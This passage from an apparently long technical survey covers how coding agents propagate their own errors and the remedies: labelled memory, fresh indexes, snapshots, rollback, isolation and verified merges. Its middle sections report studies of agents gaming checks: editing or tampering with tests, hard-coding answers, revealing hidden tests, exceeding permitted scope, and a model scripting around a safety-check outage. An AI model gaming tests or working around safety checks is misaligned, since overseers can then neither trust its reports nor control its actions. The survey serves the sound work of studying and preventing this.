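Project instruction files have a similar influence. A harness usually loads such a file at the start of a session to explain the project's conventions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave two coding agents a file that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices and the code in 4%. One of them, Claude Code, nearly always mentioned the conflict in its final reply but usually followed the file anyway. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated line mattered only if the task led the agent to what the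 line described. A note like the billing agent's false rounding convention could therefore do harm, because it gives a definite rule and the agent finds it when searching for one.

The studies differ in how much of an agent's work they cover and in how the text reaches the model:

| Study | Text the model or tool uses | How it gets there | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | Code and function links after an edit | Code lookup | One edit, no agent |
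| Weng and colleagues | Old code by human programmers | Researchers supply it | One piece of code |
| Xiong and colleagues | The agent's past solutions | Similarity search | Many tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lessons or full records | All of it is in view | Many tasks |
| Cerruti and colleagues | Records of permissions | All of it is in view | Many sessions |
| Shang and colleagues | Skills | All of it is in view | Many tasks |
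| Zhao and colleagues | Lessons and full records | Mostly retrieval | Many tasks |

An agent that saves and rereads notes within one episode goes through the same loop over a shorter time. It will usually have rewritten its notes fewer times, and the original events may still be in the transcript, so the harm is probably smaller.

### Remedies for search and memory

**Labels.** The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its author, its date, the evidence behind it and how the agent derived it. In the shipping example, a label such as "written by this agent at step 12, untested" would show that both results come from the same guess. The method in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) applies the same idea to checking new memories. It compares each new memory with the agent's earlier interactions and doesn't count previous memories based on the same history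 as independent evidence.

A claim labeled with its source can still be wrong, and it's unclear how much weight a model will give the label. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) found that records of where text came from were a useful addition to ordinary search in some cases, but not a replacement for it.

**Lower rankings.** A search program can use labels to exclude the agent's own text or reduce its score. Multiplying the cosine similarities of the agent's two passages by 0.4 lowers them to 0.38 and 0.32, which moves the delivery company's guide into first place. With word matching, the same penalty leaves the agent's note first at 5.2 and the guide last at 1.6. Penalizing the agent's text does little for a correct passage that shares few words with the query.

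Excluding self-written text also removes the agent's good work. If the agent has correctly changed a function's arguments, a search that leaves out the change returns the old version of the function, as in Weng and colleagues' experiment. Cerruti and colleagues kept only permission records whose sources all had the authority to grant the permission. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93% to 53%, partly because the filter deleted valid records that also cited a colleague.

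An agent that keeps its full history alongside its summaries can check the summaries or rebuild them. Rebuilding the permission records from the full history after every third block of messages lowered unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, with no loss of legitimate actions on average, but required up to three times as much input text. New errors can also enter soon after a rebuild. In one test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% right after a rebuild and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

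Agents can copy errors even from full records of their own work, as Xiong and colleagues' agents did. By contrast, many of the records that Zhang and colleagues used came from successful attempts or included correct solutions.

**Checks before saving.** Shang and colleagues tested each new skill on 14 separate tasks and had a model review it, then kept only skills that improved results in combination. The agent reached 72% with 37 skills. Leaving out the individual test runs lowered this to 62%. Within a single episode, an agent seldom has spare tasks for trying out a note, but before saving a claim, it can often run a test or reread the source document.

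**Fresh indexes.** A search tool can wait until every part of its index reflects the latest edit, or return a complete older version and label it as old. Shi's tool waits, and typically returned a fully updated answer 0.7 to 1.2 seconds after an edit. *CodeNib* (2026) notes that an edit affects word indexes, vectors and maps of function calls differently, so each needs its own way of updating. The tool should check that its results are current when it returns them, because files can change while the index is updating or a long query is running, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. A fresh index prevents obsolete calls, but it also lets the agent's next search return its latest mistakes.

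## When changing its own inputs raises an agent's score

The billing agent saved its own faulty totals as the expected result of a test because it hadn't noticed the error. Another agent might write the same test because a passing test raises its score. If an agent can change something its score depends on, such as a test file, it can raise the score by doing better work or by making the test easier to pass.

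### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues studied this problem in learning algorithms. In their terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would raise performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior however long it trained. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict, because this would raise its score without making it better at predicting. The incentive stays hidden if nothing in training connects its recommendations with which users it has later.

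Researchers built two small problems, called unit tests, to find out when an algorithm acts on such an incentive anyway. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and the loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both then gives an average loss of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces the average loss to about 1.25, but only because the program has made the second number easier to predict.

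In the second unit test, an agent chooses at each step to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it is giving up current reward to improve its future inputs.

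### Why some algorithms find the incentive

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests, but they often failed when Krueger and colleagues added meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts the learners. The researchers mainly used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only for the current step, but the copying favored learners whose earlier choices had led to higher scores later.

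Failures occurred even when the copying happened at every step, which left no time for a learner to benefit from giving up immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is correlation between a learner's current and earlier choices. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is collecting the reward for that earlier choice.

Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, can fail for the same reason without any meta-learning. The agent records about −0.5 for defecting during stretches when it mostly defects, and about 0 for cooperating during stretches when it mostly cooperates. The two averages can end up about equal, although defecting earns a reward 0.5 higher in every situation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This required a special starting point, which included an artificial memory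 of a bad result from defecting; without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its environment in a way that pays off later, the benefit then goes to the next learner placed there. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

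Context swapping did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users return more often if they like the top article, and seeing a topic increases their interest in it, so any recommender will change its audience. Population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made them change the audience faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, they caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it. Context swapping did not significantly affect this extra change. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable for this experiment because the simulated audiences become different from one another, and the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another.

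These are all toy settings with the feedback built in by hand. They show that changing the training method can expose an incentive even when the score stays the same, but not how often a language-model agent would act on such an incentive.

Such an agent often has an obvious incentive to steer its own inputs, because reinforcement learning on whole episodes rewards steering as well as learning. Developers could in principle give the workspace to a different agent at each step and reward each agent only for its own step. This would remove the incentive to weaken tests, but also the incentive to leave tidy code for later steps.

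### Feedback loops with fixed weights

An agent can also learn to exploit a score during an episode. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking in training from reward hacking at run time, when the weights stay fixed and the model adapts through its context. Pan, Jones and colleagues described run-time reward hacking in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). The model may refine its output or its policy (how it approaches the task), and harmful side effects can grow in either case as it responds to feedback.

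For example, an agent might send payment reminders, see how many customers pay, and rewrite the text every day. If harsher wording brings in more money, the reminders may gradually turn into threats. Policy refinement could begin when an error blocks a command. The agent then looks for another way to reach its goal and may find one the user would not have allowed.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to feedback that is partly wrong. They swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems and left the other tests correct. The model had up to eight turns. After each attempt, it saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program, but it could not edit the tests.

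All six models solved fewer problems after revising than on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over the turns, although it steadily improved on a version of the problems with correct tests. GPT-5 often followed a wrong test on one turn and undid the change on the next.

Much of what Chen and colleagues call reward hacking looks more like misplaced trust. For most models, 40–70% of the errors were "semantic drifting", in which the model reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Hard-coding, or writing the expected answer directly into the program, was fairly rare. The main exception was a small model, Qwen3 8B, after reinforcement learning on coding problems. The researchers classed 855 of its revisions as hacking, up from 229 before the training, and about half of the 855 were hard-coded answers. When the training also included wrong tests, the total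 fell to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark.

Rewriting its instructions can also make an agent less likely to exploit loopholes in them. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited loopholes in their instructions 50–70% of the time. Having the model criticize its own answer and then revise the instructions that led to it typically reduced this by over 90%. An agent allowed to rewrite its instructions could also introduce new loopholes.

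### Agents that change their own tests

A coding agent can usually edit the tests it will later run to check its work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changing whatever decides whether a program is correct, including tests, stored expected outputs, and settings that skip a test.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily agents cheat on coding tests. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written requirements. For example, a test might require a function to return two different answers for the same input. They told agents to follow the written requirements, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No correct program could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

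GPT-5 passed 54% of the real software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and 76% of those where a single expected result was wrong. On short programming puzzles with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the contradictory software tasks mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied both halves of a contradictory test.

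Averaged over all models, letting agents resubmit after seeing failed tests raised the cheating rate on contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38% and the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The wording of the instructions sometimes had a much larger effect. On contradictory puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. Protecting the tests stops agents from editing them, but not from using tricks such as an object that compares as equal to everything.

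These rates come from tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary work.

### Recent models

Anthropic has used a similar set of impossible coding problems. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of them without a prompt discouraging cheating and 20% with one. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

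Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in about 0.06% of agentic coding episodes during training, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Cheating here means obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, so the figures don't measure edits to an agent's own tests. Every model in the comparison attempted to cheat far more often, in roughly 20–28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. On new computer-use tasks designed to reveal such behavior, Mythos 5.1's rate was around 15%. Anthropic had found that some of its training environments rewarded shortcuts such as guessing passwords, and that the behavior carried over to other environments.

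The card also describes an agent changing what it would read in future sessions. While a safety check was down, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around such outages and saved it as a skill. Anthropic found behavior like this, working around safety checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests, which gave the model a more useful input. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

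The newer GPT-6 Astra seems to respect limits better. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This evaluation measured whether agents stay within their permitted scope, not how they treat tests.

### Exploitation or an honest mistake?

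A wrong test looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the task or wanted an easy pass. Comparing results on tests the agent can and cannot see doesn't show which happened either. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but did worse on hidden tests that combined the features. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

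The researchers call this gap reward hacking. One case was a clear exploit, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that tried to build a working program and failed would also produce a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of ability explains part of the gap.

Unclear requirements also make the distinction harder to draw. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hard-coded test answers in 0–2.1% of 145 clearly worded problems and in 22–44% of ambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so each agent did this in two to four of them.

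An agent's explanation can help but is not conclusive. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.1 prioritized an outdated setting, as the altered test demanded, and justified this as compatibility with older programs. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task. *The Verification Horizon* lists as tampering a case in which an agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then wrote a separate test file to check a bug. Programmers routinely write such files, and the agent left the existing tests unchanged.

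Changing the agent's options gives more informative evidence. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 could evidently recognize most of the faulty tests, so honest confusion can't explain most of its earlier passes. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, whose passes could still reflect either confusion or knowing cheating.

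For tests that an agent writes itself, researchers could vary two things separately: whether the tests count toward its score, and whether it can see the facts it needs. If a lenient test is one that accepts a wrong program, then

```
effect of the score  =  P(lenient test | tests count)
                      − P(lenient test | tests don't count)

effect of the facts  =  P(lenient test | facts hidden)
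                      − P(lenient test | facts visible)
```

Exploitation should depend strongly on the score, even when the agent can see the facts. Honest mistakes should depend little on the score and mostly disappear once the agent can see the facts. None of the studies described here varies both the score and whether the agent can see the facts.

The billing example allows a simpler check. A researcher could restore the episode to step 20, show the agent the company's rounding rule, and let it continue. If the agent had made an honest mistake, it should correct both the helper and the expected totals. If it understood the rule but kept the false totals so that its test would pass, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

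## Snapshots, rollback and isolation

Restoring the billing agent to step 20 requires a copy of everything it could have changed by then. A snapshot is a saved copy of a state that someone can read or restore later, and rollback means returning to one. Isolation hides the effects of one piece of work from other work until someone accepts them. Programmers and database engineers used all three long before language models existed. They are harder to apply to agents, because an agent's state includes a transcript as well as files.

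### Saving and separating files

The simplest method is a file checkpoint. The harness copies each file before the agent edits it, and a rollback restores the old version. This covers only the edits that the harness detects. If the agent runs a script that rewrites 40 files, a harness that monitors only the editing tool has no earlier copies of them to restore.

Version control programs such as Git save more. A Git commit records every file the project tracks. Each agent can have its own working copy of the files and its own branch, which is a separate line of commits. A merge combines that branch with the shared main branch, and Git reports a conflict if both have changed the same lines. Git doesn't save databases, running programs or files the project tells it to ignore.

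Copy-on-write containers give each agent a separate environment, including installed software. All the agents start from the same base files. When an agent changes a file, the system writes a private copy and leaves the base unchanged. If the base takes up 10 GB and each of 20 agents changes 50 MB of files, the total is 11 GB, compared with 200 GB for 20 full copies. To discard an agent's work, the harness deletes that agent's private files.

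| Device | What it saves, and when | What the agent reads | How others get the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checkpoint | Each file, before an edit | The live files | At once |
| Git branch | All tracked files, at each commit | Its own branch | A merge into the main branch |
| Copy-on-write container | The base once, then each changed file | The base plus its own changes | The harness copies out the changes |
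| Database snapshot isolation | All committed data, when a transaction starts | That data plus its own changes | A commit, unless someone else has changed the same items |

Some agent software also saves the episode's progress. *MatOS* (2026) lists LangGraph, whose checkpoints allow recovery and branching, and DeepSeek Harness, which logs events for recovery and replay. A replay has to reuse the model's recorded outputs, since the model might produce different ones the second time.

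### Two good edits that break a program together

Snapshot isolation comes from databases, where many users change data at the same time. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, defined it for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that succeed or fail together:

1. When a transaction starts, the database gives it a snapshot of all the data committed so far.
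2. The transaction reads from this snapshot and from its own changes. It doesn't see what other transactions commit in the meantime.
3. When the transaction tries to commit, the database checks whether another one has changed any of the same items since the snapshot. If so, the later transaction fails and has to start again.

Agents on separate Git branches work much the same way. Both systems compare only what each party *writes*, which allows an error called write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives the example of a hospital that always needs a doctor on call. Two transactions each see that Alice and Bob are on call. One takes Alice off and the other takes Bob off. They change different rows, so both succeed and nobody is on call.

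Now suppose that the billing program rejects negative payments in two places, the web form and the payment module. One agent is tidying the form and another the payment module. The first agent sees that the payment module has a check and removes the one in the form as a duplicate. The second sees the check in the form and removes the one in the payment module. If r1 is a read by agent 1, w1 a write and c1 a commit, then

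```
r1[form] r1[pay]   r2[form] r2[pay]   w1[form]   w2[pay]   c1   c2
```

*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives a similar history and traces the problem to a constraint linking the two items. Here, the constraint is that at least one check must remain. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have found only one check left and kept it. Git merges both edits without a warning because they are in different files. Each branch still has one check, so a test that submits a negative payment passes on both branches and would fail only on the merged program.

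A stricter rule rejects an agent's work if anything the agent *read* has changed since it started. This prevents write skew but rejects a lot of good work. Suppose a project has 2,000 files, and an agent reads 200 of them and changes 10. If a colleague meanwhile changes 10 files at random, the chance that they include one the agent changed is about 5% (1 − 0.995^10), and the chance that they include one it read is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A database can usually rerun a failed transaction quickly, but an agent might have to repeat hours of work.

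*Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a commercial database that offers only snapshot isolation. Its customers avoid write skew by designing their data so that any two transactions that could together break a rule have to write to the same item. Programmers could similarly keep all payment checks in one short file.

Another option is to run tasks in parallel only when they can't interfere with each other. FormaTheoria, a system in which AI agents translate mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check, runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes with global effects one at a time. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that this was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

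### Searching a frozen original

A developer can use a snapshot as a fixed source for searches, as a state to return to after a failure, or as a shared starting point for several attempts.

For the first use, the harness indexes the codebase before the agent starts and never updates the index. The agent edits its working copy, but its searches return only the original code. With a frozen index, the billing agent's search at step 40 could not have returned `round_cents`, though the agent could still have found the helper by opening the file or rereading its transcript.

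But the agent can't find its own good work either. If it writes a discount function at step 30 and searches for one at step 50, it finds nothing and may write another. After renaming a function, it may make obsolete calls like those Weng and colleagues observed. A database transaction under snapshot isolation avoids this problem because it can read its own changes.

A rough calculation shows when freezing would pay off. Take the searches for which the agent's own edit is the most relevant result. As in the earlier example, suppose the agent makes a new error 2% of the time after reading a correct edit and 60% of the time after reading a faulty one. Suppose also that it makes an error 20% of the time if the search hides the edit. If a share c of its edits are correct, then

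```
error rate with live search    =  0.02c + 0.6(1 − c)
error rate with frozen search  =  0.2
```

If 95% of the edits are correct, live search leads to errors 4.9% of the time, far less than the 20% for frozen search. Freezing helps only if the agent gets more than about 31% of its edits wrong. These rates are invented, but a frozen source seems best suited to material the agent shouldn't be changing, such as specifications and outside documentation. For code, the harness could search both the frozen and live versions and use authorship labels to distinguish them.

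### Undoing a failed attempt

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services and undo any repair that makes things worse. Before a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares a severity score from before and after, which combines alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines:

```
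keep the repair  if  severity(after) ≤ severity(before)
undo it          otherwise
```

Only one agent at a time may change the service, and every command it uses must be reversible. The system refuses destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It saves each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the command affected, and undoes changes starting with the most recent.

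If the undo works perfectly, the severity after a completed attempt is never higher than it was at the start, because any attempt that would end higher is undone. In one example, an agent installs a faulty software image and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo brings it back to 15. But the service is live, so customers may experience the higher severity while the attempt is running. The rule also leaves in place any damage that doesn't raise the severity score, such as a billing program that is a cent off and would trigger no alert.

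On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues consider undoing and retrying key to this result. But the systems also differ in their tools and in how they divide the work, so the improvement is not the effect of undo alone. There is also little evidence from everyday use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, found that evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test setups. Apart from studies of agents that operate clouds, it found only one production study of agent applications.

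### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

If the billing agent discovers its rounding mistake at step 70, restoring the snapshot from step 6 would also discard 64 steps of mostly good work. Undoing only the mistake would be better, but it is harder than it sounds.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that modify their own harnesses, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. For each change, the model also wrote a procedure to undo it, including what to record beforehand. For instance, to undo raising a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the agent would need to have saved the original value of 30 seconds. The researchers then tested whether the procedure also worked when the harness started in other states.

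In 600 tasks, the model made 478 changes that improved the harness, but 197 of these (41%) failed the undo test. All 96 improving changes to settings passed, while 75 of 76 changes to middleware failed. Middleware is a sequence of programs that handle each request in turn, so an undo has to restore their order as well as their contents.

Most of these changes could in principle be reversed, but the model had to write its procedures in a small language that had no command for restoring such a sequence. With more commands, feedback and up to four attempts, it produced working procedures for 180 of the 197.

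A separate experiment with 300 tasks made one change, then a second, legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first:

| Method | Second change elsewhere | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0% | 0% |
| Restore only what the first change touched | 100% | 53% |
| Run the model's undo procedure | 81% | 44% |

Restoring everything always fails this test because it also erases the second change. The targeted snapshot did better than the model's procedure and took up less space, averaging 178 bytes compared with 394. A copy of the whole harness took up 1,165 bytes. These harnesses are tiny, so the figures are a poor guide to the space needed to save a large codebase. Sah and colleagues also found that the model needed two to three calls and roughly 3,400 to 4,300 tokens per task to write undo procedures for a set of new tasks.

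The results in the right-hand column reflect an old database problem that Berenson and colleagues explain. If one transaction changes an item and a second changes it again before the first has finished, undoing the first by restoring the item's original value would erase the second change. Databases prevent this by locking an item until the transaction that changed it is complete. Within one agent's episode, later edits often build on earlier ones, so a lock would stop the work.

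Even a perfect targeted undo of the billing agent's mistake would restore only the file containing `round_cents`. It would leave the copy of the helper in the refunds module, the test with the faulty totals and the note about the project's convention. To remove those too, the harness would have to identify which later decisions relied on the first one. Shang and colleagues ran into the same problem with skills that an agent had based on faulty ones.

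### Trying several branches

A snapshot also lets an agent try several approaches from the same point. The harness runs each attempt in its own copy, compares the results and deletes all but one copy. Sah and colleagues mention Shepherd, a system that can split off, replay and discard parts of an agent's run.

The benefit depends on how well the harness can pick the winner. Suppose that each attempt has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others. With four branches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^4 = 87%. If the harness picks a branch at random, the chance of getting a good one is still only 40%. If it picks from the branches that pass a test, and the test passes every good branch and 20% of bad ones, then

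```
P(a branch passes)            =  0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2        =  52%
P(at least one passes)        =  1 − 0.48^4             =  95%
P(the chosen branch is good)  =  0.95 × (0.40 / 0.52)   =  73%
```

The branches also inherit any error made before the snapshot. If the billing agent branches at step 20, every copy starts with the faulty helper, so four copies may agree on a total and all be wrong.

### When the files and the transcript disagree

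Returning from step t to step i should restore the transcript (h), the workspace (w) and the retrieval store (m), but many of the devices above restore only files. The agent then continues from a mixed state:

```
full rollback:             (h_i, w_i, m_i)
files only:                (h_t, w_i, m_t)
transcript only:           (h_i, w_t, m_t)
```

If a harness rolls back only the files, the transcript still describes edits that no longer exist. The agent may call a function that has disappeared, which at least produces an error. Worse, it may read "refunds finished, all tests pass" in its transcript and submit the project without the refunds module.

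If the harness rolls back only the transcript, the agent finds changes it doesn't remember making. It may take them for a colleague's work and trust them more than it should, or it may make the same changes again. For example, rerunning a database update could apply a discount to the same invoice twice.

Mixed states can also cause a distribution shift of their own. An ordinary episode never pairs a transcript from step 70 with files from step 6, so a model trained only on ordinary episodes has had no practice with that combination. Telling the agent what the harness has restored should help, as should having it reopen the important files before it continues. *MatOS* makes a similar point about scientific work, where a system must check after an interruption whether its existing inputs, records and results still support the next step.

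A full rollback avoids these mismatches, but it also removes any record of what went wrong, so the same model in the same state may well repeat the mistake. The harness can add a short warning, such as "rounding to even gave wrong totals", without putting the whole failed attempt back in the context. FormaTheoria keeps a record of failed approaches for this reason. The warning should describe the failure rather than contain the faulty work, because Cheng and colleagues found that models follow a wrong draft even after it has been identified as wrong.

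### Fresh transcripts for subtasks

Isolation can also apply to the transcript. The main agent writes a description of a subtask, and the harness starts a sub-agent with only that description in its transcript. The sub-agent does the work, and the main agent reads only the summary it returns. If a project has ten subtasks of 30,000 tokens each, a single agent would start the last one with 270,000 tokens of earlier work in its transcript, while a sub-agent would start with only the description.

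A mistake in one sub-agent's reasoning can therefore reach another only through a summary, a task description or the files. Isolating sub-agents discards context more selectively than a sliding window does, because the main agent keeps the user's instructions and the overall plan. Errors in shared files remain, however. In SlopCodeBench, the agents' code got worse even though they started every checkpoint with a fresh transcript.

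Summaries can also pass errors on. If a sub-agent reports "Rounding is done and tested", the main agent may assume the job is finished, while "I tested one amount, 13.5 cents" would show it what is left to check. The main agent can also pass errors to the sub-agent. If its description says to use `round_cents`, the sub-agent receives the mistake as an instruction, without the history that might have made it suspicious.

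Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another like tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. This suggests giving each sub-agent a narrow task and asking it to return specific evidence, such as the files it changed, the tests it ran and what it didn't check.

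A fresh transcript also helps with review. A reviewer that hasn't read the author's reasoning can form its own view of what the code should do, much as Cheng and colleagues' filtering method uses an independent plan. The reviewer may still miss the same errors as the author if both use the same model.

### Payments and messages

If the billing agent has already emailed the faulty statements, restoring the code doesn't unsend them. The company can only send corrections and refund the difference. A rollback can make matters worse by deleting the agent's record of what it sent.

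*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the same team as "EvoUndo", tested what happens when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. An agent charges a customer, and the connection drops after the payment goes through but before the reply arrives. The transcript now contains an error message, although the customer has paid. The comparison left out snapshots because an agent can't save and restore someone else's payment system.

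Each workflow ran twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they completed only 46.7% of the matching runs with a lost confirmation. Under a rule that repeats any failed call up to three times, 53% of runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced duplicates in 66% of runs under the same rule. These duplicate rates reflect the rule at least as much as the models' judgment, because the rule itself repeats the call.

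Two methods worked better:

- **Labeling each request.** The agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, and the server ignores a second request with the same label. This works only if the server supports it, as three of the 12 services did. When the researchers added support to all 12, two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases instead of 33%, with no duplicates.
- **Checking before retrying.** The agent looks up whether the action went through before it tries again. On four workflows, this raised the recovery rate from 43% to 75%.

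The benchmark's harness calculates each label from the content of the request, so if an agent needed to make two identical payments within one task, the server would ignore the second.

Recovery depended on when the fault occurred. If it occurred before the action began, all the methods recovered about 77% of runs on the four workflows, and repeating the call was safe. If it occurred halfway through, retrying and labels never worked, and checking first worked 26% of the time. In one case, an interrupted Git command left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The agent needed a way to repair the half-finished state, not just information about it.

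It is safer to delay actions that no one can undo. A harness can hold the agent's emails and payments in a queue and send them only after someone accepts the work. Until then, the agent can revise a queued message as easily as a file. This doesn't work if the agent needs a reply to continue.

### Checks before work enters shared state

Work leaves an isolated copy only after passing an acceptance check. The agent finishes the work on its own branch and submits it. The harness combines it with the latest shared version, runs the check on the result, and either merges the work or returns it with an explanation. It checks the combined version because of write skew, in which concurrent changes that are valid separately break a constraint when combined.

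Suppose that a share e of submissions are wrong, and the check accepts every correct submission but misses a share m of the wrong ones. Then

```
share of accepted work that is wrong  =  e × m / (1 − e + e × m)
```

If 10% of submissions are wrong and the check misses a fifth of the wrong ones, 2.2% of accepted work is wrong, and other agents will build on that work. If the check catches every wrong submission, the agents' failures waste only time and computing, however often they happen.

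Formal mathematics comes close to this ideal, because a computer checks every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof contains 13 million lines and relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the same 10% of submissions had been wrong and the check had missed a fifth of those, about 640 of the theorems would have been wrong. A check that missed one in a thousand wrong submissions would still have let in about three, and a single false theorem can invalidate everything that depends on it.

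Even with a reliable checker, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which. It also stores each statement and its proof in separate files, so that agents can work in parallel without editing the same ones. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, reports that agents without such a map also duplicated work.

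The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The agents could keep these parts because a proof that Lean has accepted stays correct whatever happens to the project around it. Ordinary code from a failed attempt is not guaranteed to stay correct in this way.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me. A team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens. Each agent had its own isolated environment and Git branch, and a grader checked every submission to the main branch. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. An earlier setup with one shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing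 power.

The second run doesn't show how much these tools contributed, because its agents also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the first proof. But the two runs do show that many agents can build on one another's work for days without errors accumulating in the result.

A larger project supports the same conclusion. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to turn the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Checking every step exposed 34 notable problems in the published record and many minor ones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument was flawed and that their proof avoids the flaw by a different route.

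### Why most work has no such checker

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program compared the final statement with the one in Lean's main community library, which is easy because the theorem fits in one line. The proof also could not contain any of the placeholders Lean allows for unproved steps, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that it contains none. FormaTheoria, which starts from the original mathematical papers, adds an independent review and passes doubtful cases to people.

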